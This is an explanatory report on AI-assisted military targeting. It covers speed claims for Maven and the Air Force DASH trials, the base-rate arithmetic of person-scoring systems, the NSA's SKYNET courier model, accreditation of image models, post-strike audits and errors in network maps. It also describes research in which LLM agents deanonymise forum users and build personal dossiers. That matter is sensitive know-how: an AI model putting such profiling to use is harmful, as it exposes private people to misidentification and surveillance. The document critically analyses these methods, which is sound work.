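Cukor's 97-to-3 split between gathering data and analysing it limits the gains from faster gathering. Suppose a target took 100 hours of staff time, 97 for gathering and three for analysis. If software did all the gathering instantly, the three hours of analysis would remain, and the same staff could handle about 33 times as many targets. In general, if gathering takes a share *g* of the time and software removes all of it, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − *g*) times its original level.

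Doing the same work with 20 people instead of 2,000 is a hundredfold gain in output per person. In the example, that leaves one hour per target, but the analysis alone used to take three. Either people spent less time on judgment, or part of the judgment moved to software or to people outside the cell.

However, Cukor was recalling intelligence work in general before the new software, while the 2,000 people staffed one targeting cell in 2003, which may have divided its time differently. The maximum speedup also depends heavily on his rough estimate. If gathering took 95 percent of the time, software could make the work at most 20 times faster without cutting analysis time, but if it took 99 percent, the limit would be 100 times.

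So the arithmetic cannot prove that people exercised less judgment, but other evidence makes both explanations plausible. Manson counted six points where humans were involved, with computers replacing people at three of them, which is a change in how the work was divided. The officer who went from two minutes to 45 seconds was spending less time on approval.

The same calculation partly supports commanders such as Cooper. A tenfold gain would cut the time per target from 100 hours to ten. If software did all the gathering, staff could spend more than three times as long on analysis of each target as before and still produce ten times as many targets. But if the fivefold gain from language models multiplies the tenfold one, the total is 50-fold and only two hours are left per target. On Cukor's numbers, people would then have to do less analysis of each target than they used to. Batir's description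 of language models finding patterns in detections suggests that software would do some of that analysis.

### Speed and scope

Several of these figures mix faster work with a wider search. Terrill reports that Maven processes about six million pages of text a day, according to officials. At two minutes a page, reading them would take 25,000 people working eight-hour days. No staff ever read that much, so the figure measures how much material Maven covers rather than how much time it saves.

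The same caution applies to counts of targets. Manson's figure of 5,000 a day is what the platform can process, and people do not necessarily examine that many cases. CSIS derives a tenfold increase from the first day of the war with Iran, when the platform helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets. But strikes also depend on aircraft, munitions and older target files, and after four days officials gave a total of a little over 2,000, an average of about 500 a day. Counts of the buildings that Israel's Gospel has proposed in Gaza likewise measure the length of a list, which depends only partly on speed.

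In a US Air Force trial, two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems in an hour, or more than 300 per problem, and ranked them all (Collins, 2026, *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*). A person trying to read every solution in the same hour would have less than 0.6 seconds for each, so in practice the ranking determines which ones a commander considers.

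### Timed trials

The trial was part of DASH, a series in which the Air Force compares software with human battle managers. DASH tests planning, which comes after target identification, and officials have quoted very different gains from it. Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* reports a sevenfold cut in decision time in the first event of 2025. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that software was about 400 times faster in the second, but that some of its plans would not have worked.

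The published results of the third event, in September 2025, did include errors as well as speed. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had to plan airstrikes, move aircraft from a damaged base and protect a drifting warship. They took about 19 minutes per plan, and evaluators judged 48 percent of their plans workable. The software took under a minute per plan, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were workable.

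This compares the best of six companies' tools with all the human planners. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training, and the operators used unclassified stand-ins for their usual systems. The winning company also reformatted all the briefing material so that its software could read it. One participant quoted in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions". The one-minute figure covers only generating a plan, so a fair comparison would add the time a person needs to finish it.

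Reports on newer trials give less information about errors. The Air Force was still analysing the data when it reported faster decisions from a related experiment in May 2026 (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* mentions workload measurements from the September 2026 event but gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

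A trial that timed intelligence analysts on the same cases with and without AI would be better evidence on target identification. No such trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to be public, though classified ones may exist. Researchers can recruit intelligence analysts. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), 32 of them made 2,544 judgments about whether images were real or AI-generated. But that study measured the effect of training and did not test whether AI made the analysts faster.

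Computer security offers the closest substitute, since its analysts also sort a long queue of machine-flagged cases, most of them harmless. In a randomised trial by Microsoft of its own product, Bono (2025) gave some analysts an AI agent that sorted emails reported as phishing. Those analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, and their verdicts were 77 percent more accurate. Part of the gain came from the order of the queue, because analysts who see the likeliest cases first find more per minute even if they judge each email no faster.

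*ContextBuddy* (2025) timed analysts as they judged individual security alerts. With an assistant that pointed them to the relevant features of each alert, they took 142 seconds per alert instead of 187 and were right 86.5 percent of the time instead of 65.4. With a second version that let them switch between the selected features and the full data, they took 183 seconds and were no more accurate than without help. These results don't fit well with the idea that friction improves judgment, though the percentages imply that the study had only about 13 participants.

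*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a similar pattern in office work. People who used generative AI on a document task finished 34 percent faster, and evaluators scored their answers 17 percent higher. On a data analysis task, they saved no significant time and scored 12 percent lower. Generative AI might therefore help an intelligence analyst read reports but hurt their analysis of call records.

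The gains in time per case are much smaller in these trials than in the Army's exercises, probably because they measure different things. The trials time only people's judgment of a prepared case, while the exercises also count searching, data transfer and waiting, which Cukor thought took most of the time. The officer's approval time, however, fell by 63 percent, from two minutes to 45 seconds, compared with cuts of 24 percent for the better *ContextBuddy* assistant and 34 percent for the document task. Confirming a tank in a picture may be easier to speed up than reading a report, but a cut that large could also mean that the officer was checking less.

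## How accurate a machine-made profile is, and how that is tested

The Army gave no error count with any of its speed figures. Errors are hard to count for software that scores people, because investigators seldom learn for certain who belonged to an armed group. How often a target profile is right depends on the examples developers gave the software, the score threshold, and how rare real targets are among the people it screens.

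### How a person-scoring system is built

Developers start from a list of people whom investigators already regard as members of a group. Colonel Yoav, who headed data science and AI at the Israeli military intelligence unit 8200, described this method at a Tel Aviv University conference covered by The Jerusalem Post. His unit takes a known subgroup, identifies its members' close personal connections, and calculates relevant features, such as how often someone changes phones. It then ranks the results, sets thresholds, and uses intelligence officers' feedback to improve the algorithm.

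Yoav said that digital methods helped to produce 200 new targets during the ten-day Gaza war of May 2021, a number that had sometimes taken almost a year to produce. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quotes him as saying that a system finds dangerous people within seconds from a list of previously incriminated ones, work that used to take hundreds of investigators weeks. The Jerusalem Post's account does not include an error rate.

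A simple model averages the features of the known members and measures how far everyone else is from that average. A more complex model, a random forest, builds many decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of tests on their features, and combines the results. Both models score people by how much they resemble the known members, which is not direct evidence of what they do.

The list of known members is usually short, and the people on it are rarely typical, because they used their phones carelessly, were arrested, or belonged to a unit that the agency was already watching. A model trained on them learns their habits, so it may miss a careful commander, and a test on the same list would not reveal this. Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, works on a similar problem in policing. *The ghost in the machine* (Grossman, 2017) reports his group's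 finding that predictive policing picks up patterns in police records, which are different from patterns in crime.

Everyone else in the data is unlabelled, and developers often treat a random sample of them as non-members because they have nothing better. In the invented district, where one adult in a thousand belongs to the group, a sample of 10,000 residents would include about ten members. The army's model, which catches three-quarters of members and wrongly flags about 0.18 percent of other people, would flag seven or eight of those ten and 17 or 18 ordinary residents. The developers would count all 25 or so as false alarms, overstating the model's false alarm rate by about 40 percent. They could also make the opposite mistake and assume that high scorers are members nobody has found yet, in which case no flag would ever count as a false alarm. Only investigating the individual people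 can settle which of them are members.

### The arithmetic of precision

Three numbers determine precision. One is the base rate, *b*. Another is the catch rate, *c*, the share of real members that the system flags. The last is the false alarm rate, *f*, the share of everyone else that it flags. Then

precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The numerator is the share of the population who are members and get flagged, and the denominator is the share who get flagged, whether or not they are members.

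Suppose that 20,000 of 1,000,000 people are members, so that *b* is 2 percent. A system that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will flag 18,000 members and 9,800 other people. Its precision is 18,000 out of 27,800, or 65 percent. If developers cut the false alarm rate to 0.2 percent, the system wrongly flags only 1,960 people and its precision rises to 90 percent.

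An official could accurately describe the first system in three ways. It wrongly flags 1 percent of non-members, 35 percent of the people it flags are not members, and it classifies 98.8 percent of the population correctly. The last figure is almost useless, because a system that never flagged anyone would be correct for 98 percent of the population. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) warns that even the term "false positive" is ambiguous and leads to misunderstandings. Readers therefore need to know whether an error rate is a share of the people screened or of the people flagged.

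Precision also changes when the same system is used on a population with a different share of members. If only 1,000 of the million people were members, a system with a 90 percent catch rate and a 1 percent false alarm rate would flag 900 members and 9,990 other people, so its precision would be 8 percent. To restore 90 percent precision, its developers would have to cut the false alarm rate to one in 10,000.

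Computer security shows how hard it can be to find rare events without too many false alarms. Software that watches a network for intruders also looks for rare events in a mass of ordinary activity, and Stefan Axelsson pointed out in 2000 that it would need a very low false alarm rate to be useful. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) put most machine-learning detectors at around one false alarm in 100 harmless events, and the rare exception at one in 1,000. Ball told Crider (2019), in *The World According to Artificial Intelligence (Part 1)*, that machine learning is "pretty good" at finding a few cases in a huge pool, but with many false positives.

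### Raising and lowering the threshold

The threshold a force sets determines both its catch rate and its false alarm rate, so it cannot choose them separately. The figures below, invented for the same million people with 20,000 members, show how the two typically move together.

| Threshold | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Members flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
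| High | 60% | 0.1% | 12,000 | 980 | 92% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| Low | 97% | 5% | 19,400 | 49,000 | 28% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 40,600 names, of whom only 1,400 are members. That is about 3.4 percent, compared with 28 percent for the whole list, because the most likely members were already on it. A commander who lowers the threshold after running out of targets is mostly adding people who do not belong to the group.

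Raising the threshold for flagging people reduces false positives, but it also misses more real members. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags anyone who matches at least a set number of suspicious attributes. If an ordinary resident matches two on average, and the attributes occur independently, about 5.3 percent of ordinary residents match five or more, 1.7 percent match six or more, and 0.45 percent match seven or more. Each increase in the threshold removes a larger fraction of the remaining false positives than the one before. But once the threshold passes the number a typical member matches, the system loses members quickly and precision improves more slowly. At an extreme threshold, precision approaches 100 percent, but the system flags hardly anyone.

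The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the matches are independent. A delivery driver who travels between towns will also visit many addresses and take calls from strangers, and may well carry two phones. His job explains all of these matches, but the model treats them as separate coincidences. In a district with many drivers, far more innocent people will exceed a high threshold than the calculation predicts.

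These choices determine the workload of the people who review the flags. The 2025 study of travel surveillance estimated from a survey that the public would consider a false positive rate of 12.7 percent justifiable in air travel. At that rate, officials across the European Union would have to make about 140,000 manual checks a day.

### SKYNET

The best-documented early attempt to score a whole population is SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme. Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked two presentations about it, which The Intercept (2015) published. The one that covers the statistics, a set of slides on detecting couriers, dates from June 2012.

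The agency had phone identifiers for a handful of couriers who served al-Qaeda's senior leaders, and it wanted to find other people who behaved like them. It had records for about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. The analysts chose to compare behaviour instead of using contact chaining. They used 80 features, according to the full set of slides in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015). One was the number of cell towers a phone had used, since couriers travelled more than most people. The second presentation, on "behaviour analytics", lists others, such as taking only incoming calls, swapping SIM cards or handsets unusually often, and visiting airports.

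The analysts tested the method on seven couriers' phones. They held out each phone in turn, trained the model on the other six, and compared the held-out phone's score with those of random Pakistani phones, which they assumed did not belong to targets. This procedure, a form of cross-validation, let them use every phone in a very small set for both training and testing.

The analysts set the threshold so that the model would miss half of the couriers, and measured how many of the random phones it flagged. They also ran the models over all 55 million phones and counted how many of the highest-scoring ones were already "tasked", the agency's term for phones it was collecting on.

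| Method | False alarm rate when half the couriers are missed | Tasked phones in the top 500 | Tasked phones in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 50% | 0.64 expected | 0.13 expected |
| Distance from the couriers' average, all features | 20% | Not given | Not given |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest with extra examples | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

The extra examples came from the agency's own intelligence reports. Analysts searched for reports containing the word "courier", took the mobile numbers from them, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. They called their findings preliminary and concluded that they were on the right track but had much work left to do.

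The main published criticism is that those rates would produce many false alarms across a whole country. Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, calculate that a false alarm rate of 0.18 percent among 55 million people would wrongly label up to 99,000 Pakistanis. Even a rate of 0.008 percent would wrongly label 4,400. They note that such a rate would be exceptionally good for a spam filter, but far from good when the result may be a defamatory accusation or a death. Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were. If there were 1,000 and the model caught half of them, about 10 percent of the people it flagged at the lower rate would be couriers. If there were 100 and it caught half, the figure would be about 1 percent.

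They also see a high risk of overfitting, which happens when a model learns quirks of its training examples instead of the general pattern. The test was too small to rule this out. Finding four of seven couriers is consistent with a true catch rate from about 18 to 90 percent. The false alarm rate is just as unreliable, because it depends on the score of whichever courier fell in the middle of the seven. In a test against 100,000 random phones, a rate of 0.008 percent means that about eight of them scored above that courier. The slides also do not make clear whether the random phones used for training were used again for testing. If they were, the model had already been trained to treat them as harmless, and the measured false alarm rate would be too low.

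The count of tasked phones is weak evidence of accuracy as well. Twenty-one in the top 500 is about 33 times what chance would give, so the model's ranking was certainly not random. But a tasked phone is one the agency had chosen to monitor, and its owner may not be a courier. The visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's intelligence service and a person described only as "Sikh Extremist". The extra training examples were phone numbers from the agency's own reports, so some may already have been tasked, and the model would score them highly if they stayed in the data it searched.

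It was fairly safe to assume that random phones did not belong to targets. Even if Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, 100,000 random phones would include only about two of theirs.

One of the model's best-known results was the high score it gave Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. In the slides, a phone that was probably his has the highest score among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and often met people close to al-Qaeda and the Taliban. He "absolutely" denied belonging to al-Qaeda, and said it was absurd to infer a journalist's affiliations from phone logs and contacts.

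Defenders of the programme can answer these criticisms in part. Hosni and Vulpiani report the reply that the model was right in one sense, since Zaidan really was "linked" to al-Qaeda. They object that a reporter's link differs from a courier's and that a classifier probably cannot tell them apart. Zaidan's case is also poor evidence that a score put an innocent man on a list. The slides include his number in the government's terrorist database, and The Intercept concluded that officials had apparently listed him before SKYNET ranked him. The presentation gives no evidence for why they listed him. His high score therefore matched an earlier judgment, which may have been wrong.

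The figure of 99,000 is also a worst case. It comes from the weaker model, at a threshold that the agency used for measurement but is not known to have used in operations. The analysts presented findings on the top 500 phones, about one in every 110,000. After the automated stage, analysts sorted the results in a step called "analytic triage", according to the ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015) page on the second presentation. How well they did this is unknown.

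The documents do not show that a SKYNET score ever led to a strike, though former NSA director Michael Hayden said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions about the programme. When SPYSCAPE, an espionage website, later asked whether the NSA still used SKYNET or something like it, the agency did not respond. According to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*, a court dismissed a related lawsuit by a New Yorker, Bilal Abdul Kareem, after the government invoked state secrets.

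### Testing image models

Developers normally test a model on held-out data, examples with known answers that they keep out of training. This works much better for objects in images, which analysts can label by eye, than for people. The main weakness of the method is that the results apply only to images like those in the test.

The older Maven figures from the previous section, about 60 percent for the system against 84 percent for analysts, illustrate that weakness. They come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024. According to Military Times, the system's rate fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* adds that its training data emphasised deserts and that it did less well in other terrain. These percentages appear to be the share of objects that the system and the analysts each identified correctly, so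 they do not give the precision of the detections that a reviewer sees.

An experimental Air Force tool did worse in 2021. Major General Daniel Simpson said it was about 25 percent accurate in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence, and he attributed this to training on the wrong data. Such a score is badly calibrated, meaning that it does not match how often the tool is right. A commander who accepted every detection rated at 90 percent would have expected one in ten to be wrong, but most would have been. A force therefore has to check its thresholds against results in the field, where the same score may correspond to a different accuracy.

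No measured accuracy rate for Maven more recent than the 60 percent figure seems to be public. The NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* page lists among Maven's achievements an improvement in accuracy to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but it gives no number and does not describe the test conditions or the people the models were compared with. The models have probably improved a great deal since 2024, so the 60 percent figure is likely out of date. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, gave Military Times a field estimate in 2026 for a different kind of system. He said that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

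In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025), the NGA's director said that nothing in targeting is more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants. He then gave a measurement of speed rather than accuracy, saying that the delay in running the models had improved by 80 percent in a year.

The NGA also accredits image models. When it launched the pilot scheme, the agency said that accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures" (NGA, 2024). By May 2025 it had accredited two models, one used by Maven and the other built by another intelligence agency or partner. Whitworth promised to keep the process quick and repeatable. In 2026 the agency invited companies to put their models through a 90-day version of the process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on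 intelligence* (2026), and accredited firms may have an advantage in winning contracts.

Accreditation can reveal that a developer tested a model on its training images or never tried it in bad weather. It assesses how developers built and tested a model, so it cannot guarantee that a particular detection is accurate in a place the tests did not cover. The scheme applies to geospatial models, and no comparable scheme seems to be public for software that scores people.

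People produce the labels used in such tests. Federal News Network (2024) reported that the agency planned to spend $700 million on labelled data. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, a senior NGA official, said in MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* that computer vision helps analysts choose which images to look at, and that the agency also feeds their observations back into its AI systems. These observations make sense as training data but would make a poor test. If the software passes over an image that contains a hidden launcher, an analyst may never open it, and the miss would then go unrecorded.

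### Checking a sample by hand

A force can also draw a random sample of the people its software has flagged and investigate each one. Suppose it samples 100 of the 27,800 people flagged at the middle threshold and finds that 65 are members. The true precision is then probably between 55 and 74 percent, so the list would contain about 7,000 to 12,500 wrong names. A larger sample would narrow that range.

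A sample of flagged people cannot show how many members the system missed. Investigators would also have to look at people it did not flag. At the middle threshold, only one in 486 of those is a member, so they would have to investigate nearly 500 residents, on average, to find one miss.

A test of a profile's accuracy is only as reliable as the investigation behind it. Checkers, like reviewers, need evidence that the model never saw, such as an informant's report. The test would be more informative if they did not know the model's score and also checked some people it had not flagged. They also need a definition of membership, because flagging a man who cooks for a brigade or pays into its welfare fund may be correct under one definition and an error under another. RUSI cites a reported misidentification rate of 10 percent for Lavender, which means little without the sample size and the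 definition its checkers used.

### Audits after a strike

After an attack, investigators can compare the profile with what they find on the ground. This comparison often measures something other than the profile's accuracy, though in principle it is the best test available because it covers real cases under operational pressure.

Suppose a force kills 1,000 people flagged at the middle threshold, of whom about 650 are members and 350 are not. If assessors check only that the man they aimed at is dead, they record 1,000 successes. If staff then enter every dead man as a militant, the official precision is 100 percent, however accurate the model was. If developers add these records to their list of known members, more than a third of the new examples are wrong, and the next version will give higher scores to people who resemble the 350 non-members. A model repeatedly retrained this way could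 become steadily less accurate while its reported precision stayed at 100 percent.

emptywheel, a national security blog, raised this problem in its commentary on SKYNET. It argued that US intelligence agencies should have to account better for the unidentified "military aged males" whom drones kill. Without names, nobody can go back and tell the analysts that the pattern in a dead man's phone records came from his job as a journalist or a trader.

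To avoid circular reasoning, an audit has to establish who the dead were from sources that played no part in choosing them, such as relatives, employers, hospital records, local reporters or the armed group's own death notices. Sylvia thinks this would be fairly easy in Gaza, given reports by journalists, the health ministry's records and the Israeli military's constant surveillance. He also notes a report that the military had stopped damage assessments for junior militants. Even a thorough audit covers only the people whom the force attacked, so it leaves out members whom the system missed and residents whom it wrongly flagged but the force never attacked.

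Such audits also need staff. Military Times, citing Politico, reported that in early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the workforce of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 percent and reduced the team that assesses civilian casualties at US Central Command from ten people to one.

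## What network maps add and where they mislead

The NSA's SKYNET models picked out phones that were used like couriers' phones, no matter whom their owners contacted. A network map instead starts from a known suspect and adds the people connected to him, however they behave. Each person is on the map because of a recorded contact that an analyst can look up, which makes a map easier to check than a model's score, although a call record does not show why two people spoke.

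### How analysts build and read a map

Software first has to decide which records belong to the same person. The delivery driver in the invented district changed his number twice, so the army holds records for three numbers. Unless the software merges them, he appears on the map as three people, each with few contacts. It can find matches by comparing the handsets, where the phones are at night and the people each number calls. It then links two people, usually only if they have had a minimum number of calls, such as three in a month, because a single call may be a wrong number.

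Analysts can then follow the links outward from a suspect or rank everyone by centrality, a family of measures of a person's position in the network. Degree centrality is the number of links a person has. Betweenness centrality measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others.

Suppose the map has five people. The rocket commander knows that the army monitors phones, so he calls only his cousin. The cousin also talks to a gunner, a lookout and the delivery driver, and the gunner and the lookout call each other. To calculate each person's betweenness, we check the six pairs among the other four people.

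| Person | Links | Pairs of others connected through this person |
|---|---|---|
| Cousin | 4 | 5 of 6 |
| Gunner | 2 | 0 |
| Lookout | 2 | 0 |
| Commander | 1 | 0 |
| Driver | 1 | 0 |

The cousin ranks first on both measures, and the commander ties for last with a parcel deliveryman. The cousin may be a courier who passes on the commander's orders, or a sociable relative whom everyone calls. The call records would look the same in either case. An analyst deciding whose phone to monitor next could reasonably choose the cousin, since most of the traffic goes through him. An officer who read the same ranking as a list of the group's most important members would mistakenly attack the cousin before the commander.

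### What each extra hop brings in

PCLOB (2014), the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews US counterterrorism programmes, gives two hypothetical examples of what a second hop can reveal. In one, target A's contact with an unknown number, B, looks ordinary, but B's records show calls to C, a number the agency is already interested in. Two suspects whom nobody had connected therefore share a contact. In the other, A often calls D, E and F. E and F always call each other around the time one of them has been in touch with A, while D has no tie to E or F, so investigators would look at E and F first. A family would produce the same pattern whenever someone fell ill, so the pattern is only a reason to look further.

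The NSA's database could also return three hops of phone records almost instantly. With subpoenas, investigators would have to send a separate request to each phone company, which could take days or longer and would normally return only the first hop. The board accepted that busy investigators might never ask about B.

Each hop also brings many more people into the map. If everybody has *k* contacts and none overlap, hop number *h* adds *k*<sup>*h*</sup> people. With 75 contacts each, a suspect leads to 75 people at the first hop, 5,625 at the second and 421,875 at the third. The invented district has only 200,000 adults, so three hops could take in all of them, and the base rate would be one in a thousand, just as if the army had started with no suspect. Two hops take in 5,700 people. Even if all 200 members of the group were among them, they would be only 3.5 percent of those people. That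 is 35 times the district's base rate, which helps an analyst choose where to look, but it is far too low for choosing whom to strike.

Real contacts overlap because a person's friends tend to know each other, which makes the true totals smaller, but a few very busy phone numbers can make them larger. According to *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO, a later and narrower NSA programme collected records on more than 19 million phone numbers in 2018. POGO calculates that this is at least 484,313 numbers per target, assuming 40 targets. Including that year's 11 new targets would bring the average below 400,000. Without overlap, POGO's figure would require everyone to have about 700 contacts. The group thinks robocalls inflated it, since a machine that dials half a town puts everyone it calls within two hops of each other.

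Analysts seem to have had little need for the third hop. *What Does It Mean When the NSA Has Your Number?* (Breslow, 2014) reports that a presidential review group found the agency had taken a third hop in only "a very few instances". PCLOB recommended a limit of two hops, and even Rachel Brand, a member who wanted to keep the programme, thought the change would not reduce its operational value.

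From late 2012, however, the court that oversees such surveillance let the NSA's database automatically run periodic searches three hops out from every approved number and put the results in a repository called the "corporate store". The board estimated that with about 300 starting numbers a year, as in 2012, the store would hold records involving over 120 million phone numbers, again without allowing for overlap. Analysts could search it for any valid foreign intelligence purpose without showing suspicion about the number they typed in, and the court's orders did not require a record of those searches.

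### Missing people and missing links

Most research on ranking people in criminal networks assumes that the map is complete. In *Garbage in Garbage out*, Yeung, Di Clemente and Lambiotte (2025) tested what happens when people are missing from it. They took four networks documented by investigators or researchers (a London youth gang, a group from the 'Ndrangheta mafia, a New York cocaine ring and the Madrid train bombers) and treated each as complete. They hid a random share of the people, ranked the rest by centrality or by newer machine-learning methods, and removed them in that order to simulate arrests. They measured how quickly the largest group of people still connected to one another shrank, and repeated the test 1,000 times for each method and each level of missing data.

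Hiding 20 percent of the people severely impaired the best methods for breaking up the networks. With complete data, the average score for the 'Ndrangheta network was 0.332, where a lower score means a faster collapse. According to the researchers' regression, hiding each additional 20 percent of members worsens the score by about 0.14. The cocaine ring, which depended on a few well-connected people, scored 0.108 with complete data and remained easier to break up than the 'Ndrangheta network when data were missing.

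The experiment probably understates the problem for an intelligence agency, because it hid people at random. In a real network, the missing people are often those who try hardest to stay hidden, such as a commander who calls only his cousin. Yeung and colleagues also simulated deliberate hiding with a method called Remove One, Attach Many, in which a leader cuts a link to one associate and that associate gains links to several others. Repeating this eight times, with six link changes each time, made the two centralised networks much harder to break up but made almost no difference to networks that were already decentralised. The scores measure damage to the whole network, not how often the top-ranked person was really the leader.

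Rankings of individuals can be even more fragile. *Effects of missing data in social networks* cites earlier advice that betweenness is probably the most useful measure for criminal networks, but reports that practitioners had seen individual scores change dramatically when one link was added or deleted. In the five-person map, a single recorded call between the commander and the gunner would move the commander from joint last to joint third by number of links. If the commander and his cousin met only in person, the commander would have no links and would disappear from the map.

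Such shifts are predictable in principle. *Robustness of Network Measures to Link Errors* (Platig, Ott and Girvan, 2013) models false and missing links and derives formulas for their effect on three centrality measures. The formulas closely matched the paper's simulations. An agency could use formulas like these to put a margin of error on a ranking, but it would first need to know what share of the links it was missing, which it cannot count when a group avoids phones.

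### False links and false merges

Yeung and colleagues added, deleted or rerouted links at random and found that these errors did less damage than missing people. One wrong link per person made little difference. With two per person, the score worsened by about 0.06 for the cocaine ring and by less than 0.01 for the London gang. This may reassure a police force that wants to break up a gang, but the tests did not measure the harm to a person wrongly linked to it.

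Random errors are scattered across the map, but a false merge moves all of one person's links to another at once. Suppose the software merges the commander's cousin with a shopkeeper of the same name on the other side of the district, and each has 75 contacts of his own. The merged man has 150 contacts and appears to be the only connection between two groups that have never met. He therefore lies between 5,625 pairs of people and gets a very high betweenness score. The shopkeeper's 75 contacts are now two hops from the commander. The calls in the merged file are real, with correct dates and times, and the only mistake is treating two men as one. To catch it, an analyst would need something the merge did not use, such as a photograph or evidence that both men were on the phone at the same moment in different places.

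Public figures on how often intelligence agencies make false merges are hard to find, but recent work on language models gives an idea of the error rates of automated matching. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had openly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent to find the person by searching the web. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to answer for 86. Each search cost $1 to $4 and took minutes. The researchers thought a human investigator might need hours, though they did not time any.

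The agent was therefore right in 90 percent of the cases where it gave a name. But every account in that test belonged to somebody it could find, as if an army had tested its scoring model only on members of the armed group. The same paper gives a formula for cases where some accounts have no match:

precision = *πt* / (*πt* + *πm* + (1 − *π*)*u*)

Here *π* is the share of accounts that have a true match. Of these, the system matches a share *t* correctly and a share *m* to the wrong person. Of the accounts without a true match, it matches a share *u* to somebody. When *π* is small, the last term dominates, just as false alarms do when a scoring system screens a whole population.

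From a separate test on Reddit users, Lermen and colleagues estimate that their method could find about 9 percent of true matches at 90 percent precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. That would require a false-match rate, *u*, of about one in a million. They tested only 5,000 accounts without a match, so the system must have made no false matches among them at that setting. That result is also compatible with a true rate of six in 10,000, in which case only about 1.5 percent of the system's matches would be right. The researchers note that results vary widely when matches are this rare.

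Other results favour the method. When the researchers matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, increasing the number of candidate accounts from 1,000 to 89,000 reduced the share of people found at 90 percent precision only from 68 to 55 percent. Much of the accuracy came from a second step, in which a stronger model compared the two profiles in detail. The models date from late 2025, and current ones probably do better.

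Matching also turns scattered records into dossiers, and the errors accumulate. If each merge is right 90 percent of the time and the mistakes are independent, a map of five people with one merge each has a 59 percent chance of containing no false merges. Du and colleagues reported in 2025 that AutoProfiler, a system of four cooperating AI agents, infers personal attributes from online posts with 85 to 92 percent accuracy. At 90 percent, again assuming independent mistakes, a dossier with ten such attributes would be entirely correct about a third of the time. A reviewer would have to find out which attributes were wrong, with few clues from a fluent summary.

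Lermen and colleagues say that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would, so the main change is in cost. At $1 to $4 each, dossiers on all 200,000 adults in the invented district would cost $200,000 to $800,000. An agency that could once afford dossiers only on people near a suspect could compile them on everyone, which would lower the base rate.

### Links that mean kinship or trade

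Even a map that included everyone and never merged two people into one would contain links that have nothing to do with an armed group. Government Executive's *Army project illustrates promise, shortcomings of data mining* (2005) describes a US Army project that harvested names from the internet. A search that brought in "Osama Bin Laden" would also bring in "Bill Clinton" because both names came up so often. Kleinsmith, who worked on the project, destroyed the data because the military was not supposed to gather information on US citizens.

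One remedy is to remove the busiest nodes. The NSA's technical staff could delete "high volume" numbers from the phone records before analysts saw them. This removes call centres, but a midwife or a mechanic can connect many strangers with too few calls to trigger the rule. The rule could also delete a phone shop that supplies an armed group. A network map would also have trouble with Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist whom SKYNET scored highly.

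Someone has to work out which links matter, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that job fell to the FBI. The New York Times' *Spy Agency Data After Sept. 11 Led F.B.I. to Dead Ends* (2006) reported that the NSA sent the bureau thousands of phone numbers, email addresses and names a month as tips, and that hundreds of agents had to check them. Current and former officials said that virtually all the tips led to dead ends or innocent Americans. The NSA got the tips by eavesdropping and by computer searches of phone and internet traffic, so not all of them came from contact chaining.

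The human check seems to have worked in these cases, in that agents looked into the people and dropped them. It took a great deal of time, and FBI officials repeatedly complained that unfiltered information was swamping investigators. If 300 agents handled 3,000 tips a month, each tip would get about two working days. A targeting cell with only minutes for each name on the same list could not check them as thoroughly.

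### What the NSA's phone records produced

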